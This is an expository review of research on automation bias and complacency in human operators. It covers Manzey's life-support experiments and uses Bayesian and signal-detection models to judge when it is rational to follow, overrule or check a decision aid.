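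Manzey and colleagues proposed that the students who followed the diagnosis still did the checks but had stopped paying attention to the results. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. They thought discounting was unlikely because these students had spent no longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid. They also doubted that the students had misunderstood the readings or interpreted them to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unequivocal.

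The times don't show whether students overlooked the contradiction or discounted it. Students who rejected the diagnosis had to work out what was really wrong, so they may have spent longer on the readings because they had already noticed the contradiction. A student who saw it and immediately dismissed it might have been as quick as one who never saw it. The comparison also included the seven students whose checks were incomplete. Manzey and colleagues accepted that their data were not conclusive and ran a second experiment.

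### Asking people what they had seen

In the second experiment, 88 engineering students used an aid that would carry out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

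Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. The table combines the results from both experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had not made all the necessary checks | 7 | 6 |
| Had made all the checks but could not recall the results correctly | Not asked | 4 |
| Had made all the checks, recalled the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | Not asked | 1 |

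The one student who knowingly overrode the readings could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 recalled all the necessary readings.

This is the best evidence for looking without seeing, but it depends on the participants' memory. Three of the four students who had made all the checks but could not recall the results said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow. The students may have misread the value because they expected it to be normal, or they may have read it correctly, forgotten it within moments, and reported what the diagnosis had led them to expect. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had not been present. Students who rejected the diagnosis had also spent time puzzling over the readings, which would have made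 the readings easier to remember.

A click also doesn't prove that someone looked. A student who had opened the same readings twenty times could have clicked out of habit with her eyes on the carbon dioxide display. Eye tracking could distinguish clicking without looking from looking without seeing. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display showing which mode their flight management system was in and still made errors about the mode. That makes looking without seeing plausible in the life-support task, but doesn't show that it happened there.

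The numbers are also very small. One of the eleven errors was a knowing override, so the true share of such errors could be anywhere from almost none to about 40 percent. The first experiment doesn't narrow this range, because nobody asked the 11 students who had completed their checks what they had seen. Together, the two experiments show that checking isn't enough to prevent commission errors, since 16 of the 29 students who made one had opened everything they needed. They provide much less evidence about how many of those 16 noticed the contradiction.

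### What one earlier failure changed

The second experiment also tested whether experience with an aid affects how people respond when it fails. The researchers divided the 88 students into four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and two did not. Within each pair, one group then received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other received 20.

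Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (20 percent) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 (5 percent) of the 44 who had seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a probability of about 5 percent. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also reports that failures had stronger effects than good experience with the aid, but it appears to describe the same experiment rather than a replication.

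All the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, but seeing it make mistakes seems to have had an effect that the warning did not. Yet Skitka's students also experienced failures, twelve in all, and on average they followed most of the wrong directives, possibly because mistakes were easier to miss in the flight task. A gauge that a student ignored returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas in the life-support task a wrong repair left the warning light red.

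People may also learn quite a narrow lesson from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 participants on a similar task in 2008. During training, some experienced faults that the aid failed to announce, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures monitored the system better and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did and made as many commission errors, apparently because they had learned that the aid could miss a fault but not that it could misdiagnose one.

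### An attentional model with two feedback loops

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* offers a single model for both failing to monitor an aid and following its wrong advice. In this model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the aid together draw attention away from other information. The person may then leave readings unopened, or open them without processing them. Either way, they can miss a fault that the aid does not report or accept a wrong diagnosis from it.

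Two feedback loops change how much a person trusts and checks an aid over time. In the positive loop, each piece of correct advice increases her trust, so she checks less. Because the aid is usually right, she suffers no harm, which encourages her to check even less. In the negative loop, a failure reduces her trust and makes her check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger, so that one failure would outweigh many successes.

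The students' ratings of trust fit this account well. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and fell sharply when the aid first went wrong. An early failure caused a similar drop, which Manzey and colleagues estimate took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for.

The students' checking is harder to explain by trust. Those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92 percent for the others, and this difference lasted throughout the session even as trust recovered. If trust controlled how much people checked, the students who had seen the failure should have checked less as their trust returned. They may instead have learned a habit or a rule, such as always opening every reading, which no longer depended on how they felt about the aid.

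Evidence for the positive loop is weaker still. Correct advice raised trust, but it did not clearly reduce the necessary checks in either experiment. In the first, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped only those that were useful but not strictly needed, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. In the second, 6 of the 44 students who had received 5 correct diagnoses followed the final wrong one, as did 5 of the 44 who had received 20 correct ones. Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops affected checking and errors, but their results support this only for the negative loop. The positive loop may still operate over months or years of work, which a session of a few hours cannot reproduce.

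The model's link between attention and effort has better support. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest. The most automated aid, which carried out repairs itself, made the difference larger. Students who used it generally opened the necessary readings for the hardest faults but often skipped the test adjustments. They never had to intervene after confirming a diagnosis, and they seem to have become less willing to intervene before confirming one.

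There is little evidence about what kind of person is prone to these errors. In Skitka's questionnaires, a preference for the computer correlated with closed-mindedness in the airplane study, intolerance of ambiguity in the car study and a preference for order in the nuclear study. These correlations were weak (0.26 or 0.27), and none appeared in more than one study. She tested about ten traits each time, so one or two chance correlations would not be surprising.

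Some failures of an aid can do more harm than others, even if the resulting errors share an origin in attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in another process-control simulation, after the aid had repeatedly worked correctly. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. A likely explanation is that people can accept wrong advice instead of diagnosing the fault themselves, as they must when advice is missing.

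The attentional model also works best when the other cues are clear. The readings in the life-support task ruled out the wrong diagnosis for anyone who understood them, so a student who paid attention to them had little reason to follow the aid. In the icing study, the evidence against the aid was ambiguous, so paying more attention to that evidence would not necessarily have changed the pilots' minds. Whether it should have changed their minds depends on how reliable the aid and the conflicting evidence were.

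## What should a rational person do when the aid and another cue disagree?

The readings in the life-support task could rule out the aid's answer, but most cues only make one answer more likely than another. To weigh such a cue against an aid that contradicts it, a person has to consider how reliable each source is, how common the fault is, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Two sources of known reliability

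Suppose the pilot's monitor indicates that engine 1 has failed, but a gauge indicates that it is working. The monitor is right 90 percent of the time and the gauge 80 percent, whether or not the engine has failed. Their errors are independent, and before looking at either, the pilot thought a failure was as likely as not.

When the two disagree, either the monitor is right and the gauge wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the monitor is wrong and the gauge right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, therefore gives a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent, that the monitor is right. The pilot should believe the monitor, but with much less confidence than its 90 percent record suggests. If the gauge had agreed, she could have been 97 percent sure.

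The same calculation is quicker with odds. The monitor favours a failure by 9 to 1 and the gauge favours a sound engine by 4 to 1, which leaves odds of 9 to 4 for a failure. Two weaker sources can outweigh a stronger one. If a second independent gauge with the same 80 percent accuracy also looked normal, the odds would change to 9 to 16, and the probability that the monitor is right would fall to 36 percent.

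If the gauge is never wrong, as in Skitka's flight task, the pilot should believe it over the monitor, however good the monitor's record is. In practice, though, she has to combine the monitor's report with her own reading of the gauge. If she misread a perfect gauge one time in ten, her reading would be no more reliable than the monitor, and when the two disagreed, each would have a 50 percent chance of being right.

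### When the fault is rare

Most flights have no engine fault. Suppose that 1 percent of flights have one, and that an alarm sounds on 95 percent of flights with a fault and 5 percent of flights without one. A gauge is correct 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a fault. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 flights if the errors of the alarm and the gauge are independent.

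| What the pilot observes | Flights with a fault | Flights without a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Alarm sounds, gauge abnormal | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
| Alarm sounds, gauge normal | 9.5 | 445.5 | 2% |
| Alarm silent, gauge abnormal | 4.5 | 940.5 | 0.5% |

The alarm's *predictive value*, the probability that there is a fault when it sounds, is 16 percent here. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that predictive value is also low for warning systems in cars because collisions are rare.

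When the gauge contradicts the alarm, the probability of a fault falls to about 2 percent. The alarm is more reliable than the gauge, and it would be right in 68 percent of such conflicts if faults were as common as sound engines. But faults are rare, so the gauge's reading of a sound engine is much more likely to be correct. A pilot who always believed the more reliable source would be wrong in about 98 percent of these conflicts.

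An alarm's silence is also evidence. An abnormal gauge reading would mean an 8 percent chance of a fault if the pilot had no alarm, but only about a 0.5 percent chance if she has one and it stays silent. A pilot who sees a needle in the red while the alarm is silent and concludes that the gauge is probably wrong may be reasoning correctly, even on the rare occasion when the engine is failing and she makes an omission error.

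### When a small probability is enough to act

A fault with a probability of 2 percent may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability of a fault. If the pilot acts, she risks a false alarm, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If she does nothing, it is *p* times the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

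If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 percent. The pilot should then act on the alarm even though the gauge contradicts it and the alarm is almost certainly false. With the figures in the table, acting is rational whenever a miss is more than about 47 times as bad as a false alarm.

The two costs should include only the harm that the decision changes. If the engine will be ruined whether or not the pilot shuts it down, its price is not part of the cost of a miss. The formula also assumes a choice between acting and waiting, but the pilot in the report's opening story had to choose which of two engines to shut down. If the two possible mistakes would be equally bad, she should shut down the engine that is more likely to have failed.

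This threshold casts doubt on the *action bias*, Skitka's name for the preference that led many students in her car study to stop even when the less reliable source had reported the problem. Suppose a fault is initially as likely as not, a source that is right 80 percent of the time reports no oil pressure, and another that is right 90 percent of the time finds nothing wrong. The probability of a fault is then 31 percent, and stopping is rational if a missed fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. A ruined engine is easily that bad. In both the car and nuclear studies, students' choices also shifted with the risks as the threshold predicts.

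This does not prove that the students chose rationally. If only 1 percent of cars had such a fault, a miss would have to be more than 220 times as bad as a stop to justify stopping. But a preference for action is a bias only if it goes beyond what the consequences justify, and counting how often people act cannot show that.

### Sources that share their errors

If the monitor and the gauge take their readings from the same temperature sensor, a broken sensor can make both wrong. Their errors are then not independent, so the pilot should give less weight to whether they agree.

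In the first example, the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, the gauge is right 80 percent of the time, and there is a 50 percent chance of a fault. If the monitor's and gauge's errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 percent of cases. Suppose the shared sensor raises this to 8 percent without changing how often each is wrong overall.

| | Independent errors | Shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
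| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Monitor right when the gauge agrees | 97% | 91% |
| Monitor right when the gauge disagrees | 69% | 86% |

Before looking at the gauge, the pilot can be 90 percent sure that the monitor is right. If the two instruments make independent errors, the gauge reading can raise or lower that confidence a lot. If they share a sensor, the reading barely changes it, because the gauge repeats most of the monitor's mistakes. When the two disagree, the most likely explanation is then a problem with the gauge itself. If the gauge repeated all of the monitor's mistakes, the monitor would be right in every disagreement.

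A person's own judgement can also share an aid's errors. If a pathologist reads a slide after seeing the AI's answer, her reading may partly reflect that answer, so she would be wrong to treat her agreement as independent confirmation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by measuring what people would decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

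### Sensitivity and criterion

The gauge in these examples reads either normal or abnormal, but many cues vary in strength. The pilot may feel anything from a faint vibration to a strong one. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes decisions based on such evidence.

Suppose that vibration readings from healthy engines form a bell curve around one average, and readings from failing engines form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The curves overlap, so a moderate vibration could come from either kind of engine. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the vibration strength above which the pilot decides that the engine has failed. If she lowers it, she will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms, and her sensitivity will stay the same.

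Researchers can calculate both from a person's or an aid's record:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. An alarm with a hit rate of 93.3 percent and a false alarm rate of 6.7 percent has z-scores of 1.5 and −1.5, so its d′ is 3 and its criterion is at the midpoint. Without the alarm, a pilot with a d′ of 2 who also puts her criterion at the midpoint will be right 84 percent of the time.

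### How strong the contrary evidence must be

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of how someone could combine their own evidence with an aid's yes-or-no answers. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this *contingent criterion model* as the usual account of such decisions. A person using this strategy has two criteria, and accepts weaker evidence of a failure after an alarm than after silence.

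The model also shows where the criteria should be. Suppose the pilot with a d′ of 2 has the alarm with a d′ of 3. Failed and sound engines are equally common, both mistakes are equally serious, and the alarm's errors are independent of hers. When the alarm sounds, the odds that it is right are 0.933 to 0.067, or about 14 to 1, so she should overrule it only if the vibration is at least 14 times as likely in a sound engine as in a failed one. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by her own d′ puts that point at 2.64 / 2 = 1.32 standard deviations below the midpoint. If the alarm is silent, she should act only if the vibration is more than 1.32 standard deviations above the midpoint.

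The average vibration from a sound engine is only 1 standard deviation below the midpoint, which is not enough to overrule the alarm. In about 62 percent of false alarms, the vibration will be too strong for her to overrule the alarm. By symmetry, she will also fail to act on about 62 percent of the failures the alarm misses.

The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give the overall result by averaging over the cases where the aid is right and those where it is wrong. For failed engines, the pilot's hit rate is

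0.933 × Φ(1 + 1.32) + 0.067 × Φ(1 − 1.32) = 0.949,

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The same calculation for sound engines gives a false alarm rate of 5.1 percent, so she is right 94.9 percent of the time. That is better than either the alarm alone (93.3 percent) or her own judgement (84 percent).

In 1,000 cases, the alarm is wrong about 67 times. She follows it in 42 of these and corrects it in 25. She also overrules it nine or ten times when it is right. In 31 of the 42 cases where she follows a wrong alarm, the vibration was on the correct side of the midpoint but too close to it to outweigh the alarm. She would have decided correctly without the alarm, and she followed it knowing that the evidence conflicted. When the other cues are uncertain, even ideal use of an aid produces errors that look like automation bias.

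The number of errors depends on how good the other evidence is. The next table compares three users who each make the best possible use of the same alarm.

| User's accuracy alone | User's d′ | Overrules beyond | Accuracy with the aid | Follows the aid when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1 | 2.64 standard deviations | 93.3% | 98% |
| 84% | 2 | 1.32 standard deviations | 94.9% | 62% |
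| 93% | 3 | 0.88 standard deviations | 97.4% | 27% |

All three users follow the same rule, though a researcher who measured only how often they followed wrong advice might call the first gullible and praise the third for being critical. The first has so little evidence of her own that she should almost always defer to the aid. The third gains most from combining the aid's advice with her own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, likewise found that combining a person's judgment with an aid's can help most when the two have similar sensitivities.

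### Unequal costs

The worked case assumes that failed and sound engines are equally common, but its result can also hold outside the laboratory, where faults are rare. A person should require more evidence of a fault when faults are rare, but less when missing one is much worse than a false alarm. If 1 percent of engines fail and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, these effects cancel out, and the pilot's two criteria are again 1.32 standard deviations from the midpoint.

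When base rates and the harm from each kind of error don't cancel out, both criteria move in the same direction. Suppose failed and sound engines are equally common, but a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The pilot should then overrule an alarm only if the vibration is at least 2.47 standard deviations below the midpoint. If the alarm is silent, she should act once the vibration is 0.17 standard deviations above the midpoint. She will follow about 93 percent of false alarms but make an omission error in only 20 percent of the cases where the alarm misses a failure. A rational pilot can therefore make commission errors at a high rate and omission errors at a low rate when misses are much worse than false alarms.

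Meyer and Kuchar point out that only the quality of the aid determines how far its output should shift the amount of evidence a person demands. How bad each kind of mistake would be does not affect this shift, so researchers can test whether someone gives an aid the right weight without knowing how much they dislike each kind of mistake.

### An aid that reports how sure it is

An alarm that either sounds or stays silent gives the same output for a borderline reading as for an extreme one, so the pilot cannot tell when its warning is doubtful. If the alarm reported the strength of its evidence, she could average that evidence with her own and give more weight to the more sensitive source.

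Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best performance that a group could achieve from the sensitivity of its members and the correlation between their observations. Bartlett and McCarley apply this *optimal weighting* model to a person and an aid. If their errors are independent, their joint sensitivity is

d′ (joint) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²).

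For the pilot and the alarm, this is √(4 + 9), or about 3.61, which means being right 96.4 percent of the time. With a yes-or-no alarm, her best possible d′ is about 3.27. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for yes-or-no aids subtracts 0.3 times the product of the two sensitivities before taking the square root. This gives 3.35, slightly above the exact figure, because they fitted the formula to many combinations of sensitivities, so it is only roughly right for any one of them.

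A graded report would also reduce commission errors. When the alarm's evidence points the wrong way, the ideal user would decide wrongly about 37 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent with the yes-or-no alarm. Many of the alarm's mistakes come from borderline evidence, and a graded report would let her see when the evidence is borderline.

Correlated errors reduce these gains. If *r* is the correlation between the two sources' errors, the best joint sensitivity of two such sources is

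√[(d₁² + d₂² − 2*r*d₁d₂) / (1 − *r*²)].

With a correlation of 0.5, the joint d′ for the pilot and the alarm falls from 3.61 to 3.06, hardly better than the alarm alone. With a correlation of two thirds, it is exactly 3, the same as for the alarm alone, so the vibration adds no information beyond the alarm. People and aids often receive correlated information, as Meyer and Kuchar note, so calculations that assume independence tend to overstate the benefit of combining them.

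### Judging reliance by results

Researchers often call reliance on AI advice *appropriate* if people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues argue that this standard leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who apply the standard to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as over-reliance.

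The pilot in the worked case, for example, follows 62 percent of the alarm's errors but rejects only 1 percent of its correct outputs, so by that standard her main fault would be over-reliance. If she overruled the alarm more readily to correct this, she would make more mistakes in total.

Guo and colleagues instead define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's recommendation. The appropriate level is the share that a rational decision maker would adopt. In 1,000 cases, the pilot's unaided judgement would differ from the alarm about 204 times. A rational pilot would follow the alarm in about 170 of these, so the appropriate level is 83 percent.

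A person can rely on an aid the right amount overall but on the wrong occasions. Suppose a second pilot also follows the alarm in 83 percent of disagreements but picks them at random. He is right only 91.8 percent of the time, which is worse than if he always followed the alarm. Guo and colleagues call this a *discrimination loss*, because he fails to distinguish when he should trust himself from when he should not. A third pilot, who always follows the alarm, has a *reliance loss*. By their definition she relies on it too much, but her accuracy is only 1.6 percentage points lower than with ideal use.

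Measuring the loss in results is better than counting accepted errors because it distinguishes trivial over-reliance from the dangerous kind. But the rational decision maker in Guo and colleagues' framework perceives all the information in a case perfectly, while a real pilot may be unable to feel a faint vibration, however well she reasons. Some of the framework's discrimination loss may therefore reflect the limits of her senses. The worked case avoids this problem by giving the ideal user the same noisy evidence as the pilot.

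### When considering advice does harm

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen reached a related conclusion in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), an analysis from about 1989. The aid in their analysis is right 70 percent of the time and its user 60 percent. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but cannot tell the good ones from the bad. When he rejects one, he has less time to solve the problem, so his accuracy falls to 40 percent. Overall, he is right 55 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent if he had never looked at the advice.

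If he accepts 70 percent of the good recommendations and 30 percent of the bad ones, he is right 66 percent of the time. Lehner and colleagues present this as a moderate improvement, and it beats his unaided 60 percent, but he would do better by accepting every recommendation. Using discretion is justified only if the gain from rejecting bad advice exceeds the loss from rejecting good advice, including the time spent deciding.

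They also consider a user who can solve only problems that the aid can solve too. They say this overlap has a small negative effect, lowering accuracy from 68 to 67 percent. However, the 68 percent comes from a different example, in which the user was much better at spotting bad advice, and the 67 percent leaves out the time penalty. Without that penalty, a user whose errors were independent of the aid's would be right 74 percent of the time, so the overlap lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. This strengthens their argument that designers should be wary of building aids that imitate human experts, because an aid that fails on the same problems as its user cannot help with them.

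### Acting on what experience has taught

The main objection to all these calculations is that people rarely know how reliable the aid and the other cues are. A pilot has no table of hit rates in front of her, and she may never have measured how well she can judge an engine by its vibration. It is therefore unfair to call her irrational for failing to meet a standard that requires those numbers.

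The usual answer is that a rational person should weigh each source by how reliable she has reason to think it is, and should learn those reliabilities from experience as well as she can. Guo and colleagues distinguish between starting with a wrong estimate of how often the AI is right and having a good estimate but failing to use it in a particular case. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct the first problem but would do little for the second.

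A rough estimate of the aid's accuracy can be good enough. In the worked case, the alarm is right 93 percent of the time. If the pilot believed it was right 84 percent of the time, she would set her criteria too close to the midpoint, but she would still be right 94.0 percent of the time. If she believed it was right 99 percent of the time, she would be right 93.9 percent of the time. Either mistake lowers her accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and she still does slightly better than the alarm alone. But if she believed it was right only 75 percent of the time, her accuracy would fall to 92.2 percent, and she would do better to follow the alarm every time. Meyer and Kuchar show that the margin for error is narrower when the person and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity. The danger is then trusting a very good aid too little or a poor one too much. *Leaving money on the table* (2025)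 notes that people in experiments tend to underuse good aids.

A person who uses an aid often can learn a good deal about its reliability. If she starts out considering every level of reliability equally plausible and then sees *n* correct outputs in a row, she should put the probability that the next one is correct at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 correct outputs, that is 95 percent. If the aid then makes its first mistake, the probability falls to 91 percent, and it takes another 21 correct outputs to restore it. The life-support students' trust also took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from an early failure, so slow recovery alone does not show that people overreact to mistakes.

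Rare events are much harder to learn about. If a fault occurs on 1 percent of flights, a pilot will meet only about ten faults in 1,000 flights, too few for her to learn whether the alarm catches 95 percent of them or 80 percent. She would have to depend on the manufacturer's tests or on records from many crews. If she does not check the alarm, she may also misjudge its accuracy, because she will notice only mistakes that have visible consequences.

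Still, judging people by their beliefs does not excuse everyone. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so they should have followed the gauges whatever they believed about the aid. Their wrong button presses were not rational commission errors like those in the worked case, unless they were at serious risk of misreading a gauge in the few seconds they had.

Jovchevski and colleagues raise a moral objection that applies whether or not people know the reliabilities. They argue that a person who follows an aid despite knowing of contrary evidence gives up some of her autonomy and neglects a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. This objection is reasonable against someone who sees the contrary evidence and gives it no weight. It is less convincing against the pilot in the worked case, who often gives way to the alarm but must use her own judgement to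 decide when the vibration is weak enough to overrule it.

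## When is it rational not to check the aid?

A pilot has to read a gauge before she can weigh it against an alarm, and reading it takes time she could spend on something else. If the alarm is almost always right, most of her checks will only confirm it. A pilot who skips them may be careless, or may have judged correctly that they aren't worth the time.

### The price of a check

Checking an aid's output pays when

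chance that the aid is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose an aid is wrong 2 percent of the time, checking catches 90 percent of its errors, and each check takes 30 seconds. In 1,000 checks, the user spends 30,000 seconds and catches 18 errors, or about 28 minutes per error caught. Checking is therefore rational only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 28 minutes of the user's time. This threshold would fall to under 6 minutes if the aid were wrong 10 percent of the time, and rise to more than nine hours if it were wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

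Checking the aid often prevents only part of the harm an error could cause. If a colleague would have caught the error an hour later, the check prevents only the harm done in that hour.

The rule also assumes that checking never leads the user to reject a correct output. Suppose the check wrongly contradicts 5 percent of the aid's correct outputs. A thousand checks would then contradict 49 correct outputs and only 18 wrong ones. If rejecting a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the user should keep the aid's answer even when the check contradicts it. The check is then useless, however little time it takes, because no result would change her decision.

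People can also vary how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates what happens when they misjudge the error rate. Its figures match a case in which every five minutes of checking cuts the chance of missing an error by 63 percent. In that case, the worker should stop once the expected time lost to remaining errors falls to five minutes, because another minute of checking would save less than a minute.

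A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will stop checking too soon, when the expected loss is still 50 minutes. She saves about 12 minutes of checking but loses 45 more minutes to errors, so she is 33.5 minutes worse off. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are spends 12 extra minutes checking and loses 4.5 fewer minutes to errors, so she is only about 7 minutes worse off. A manager who timed them both would probably prefer the first worker because she spends less time checking.

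These losses apply when errors are common or costly enough for even the over-trusting worker to do some checking. *Counting the Bandages* points out that when little is at stake, a worker who knows the true error rate will check very little too. A short check therefore does not prove that the worker trusts the aid too much.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki raised a similar problem for research on complacency, meaning monitoring that falls short of some standard. Researchers had often inferred complacency from failures that people missed. But someone monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers can claim complacency only if they show that she looked at an instrument less often than was optimal.

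They also objected to the blame that the word implies. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in safety investigations, quotes their remark that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In later work, Moray used *eutactic* for monitoring at the optimal rate and *scepticism* for monitoring more often than that. A critic who can identify only too little monitoring, or only too much, probably hasn't worked out the optimal rate.

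### Deriving an optimal rate

A simple case shows what the calculation involves. Suppose each look at an instrument costs *k* seconds, a fault begins on average every *M* seconds, and each second that it goes unnoticed adds *c* seconds of repair work. If the pilot looks every *T* seconds, a fault will wait *T*/2 seconds on average before she sees it. Her average cost per second is

*k*/*T* + *cT*/(2*M*),

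which is lowest when *T* = √(2*kM*/*c*).

If checking the aid takes 2 seconds, a fault begins every 50 hours on average, and each second of delay in noticing it adds 5 seconds of repair work, an operator loses the least time by checking about every 6 minutes. An experimenter who gave her one minute to report each fault would record her as missing about five out of six, even though she was checking at the best rate. If faults were 100 times rarer, the best interval would be ten times longer, about an hour.

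To apply the formula to a real job, a researcher would need to know how often faults occur, how much harm a delay does, and what the person neglects while checking. The formula also assumes that one check always reveals any fault. An experimenter can control all of this in a laboratory, but in a cockpit the failure rate of very reliable equipment may be uncertain.

A different calculation applies to gauges whose needles move constantly, because each reading soon goes out of date. In the 1960s, John Senders used a theorem about signals to predict how often people should look at such gauges. If the fastest part of a signal repeats *W* times a second, an observer needs at least 2*W* readings a second to reconstruct the signal. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his experiments, including four in which five high school students watched six dials.

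The fastest dial had a *W* of 0.48, so the theorem required 0.96 looks a second. The line that Senders fitted to his results gives only about 0.47. For the slowest dial, the theorem required 0.06 looks a second, and the line gives 0.2. The students seem to have checked the fast dial too little and the slow one too much. However, an observer who can also see how fast a needle is moving needs only half as many looks. By that standard, the students checked the fast dial almost exactly often enough, so any judgment of them depends on how much a researcher thinks a person can take in at a glance.

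Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students and found a similar pattern. They also recorded where each needle was when a student looked, which Senders had not been able to do. How likely students were to look at a dial depended on its needle's position and speed. This makes sense, because someone who has just seen a needle far from its limit can safely wait longer before looking again. Researchers therefore can't judge monitoring only by counting looks.

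Carbonell's model, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, is closer to the rule for checking an aid. Looking at one instrument postpones looking at the others, so the person should next look at the one with the highest risk. The risk is the harm from crossing the instrument's limit multiplied by the probability of crossing it, and that probability grows with the time since the last look. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) calculated how long a supervisor should wait before taking a new reading by estimating in advance how much it would improve the next control setting.

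People sometimes check more often than such models recommend. In an experiment reported in *Supervisory sampling and control*, people chose when to sample a changing signal and had to predict it in between. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when these were optimal.

### Replies to the objection

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tested the claim that people become complacent about automation. They calculated the optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with data from an earlier study. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

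In this model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That is surprising, since a more reliable aid should normally need less checking. Perhaps the penalty for looking was so small, compared with the penalty for missing a failure, that frequent looking was best at every level of reliability. The participants fell short of the optimum, so Bagheri and Jamieson have not completely ruled out neglect. Still, the participants improved, which suggests that they were learning how to divide their attention rather than becoming neglectful.

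Parasuraman and Manzey defended the concept of complacency in their 2010 review. They accepted that it requires a standard for monitoring, and defined complacency as monitoring below that standard with a visible effect on performance. They also drew on studies that measured monitoring directly, through eye movements or logged checks, so the evidence was no longer limited to missed failures. In the life-support task, for example, researchers knew which readings each diagnosis required.

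This answers only part of the objection. A list of required readings defines a complete check, but doesn't show that a complete check is worth the time and effort. People's tendency to favour manual tasks over the automated one doesn't show complacency either. Manual tasks need constant attention and the automated one seldom needs any, so an optimal monitor would also favour the manual tasks, up to a point.

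Skitka's flight task is harder to reconcile with Moray and Inagaki's argument, because the students could check a directive by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong. Six of the aid's 94 directives were wrong, so a student who checked them all would have caught an error about every 16 glances. If a glance took one second, checking was worthwhile as long as avoiding a wrong response was worth about 16 seconds of attention. The students' joystick scores gave no sign that they had used the saved attention elsewhere.

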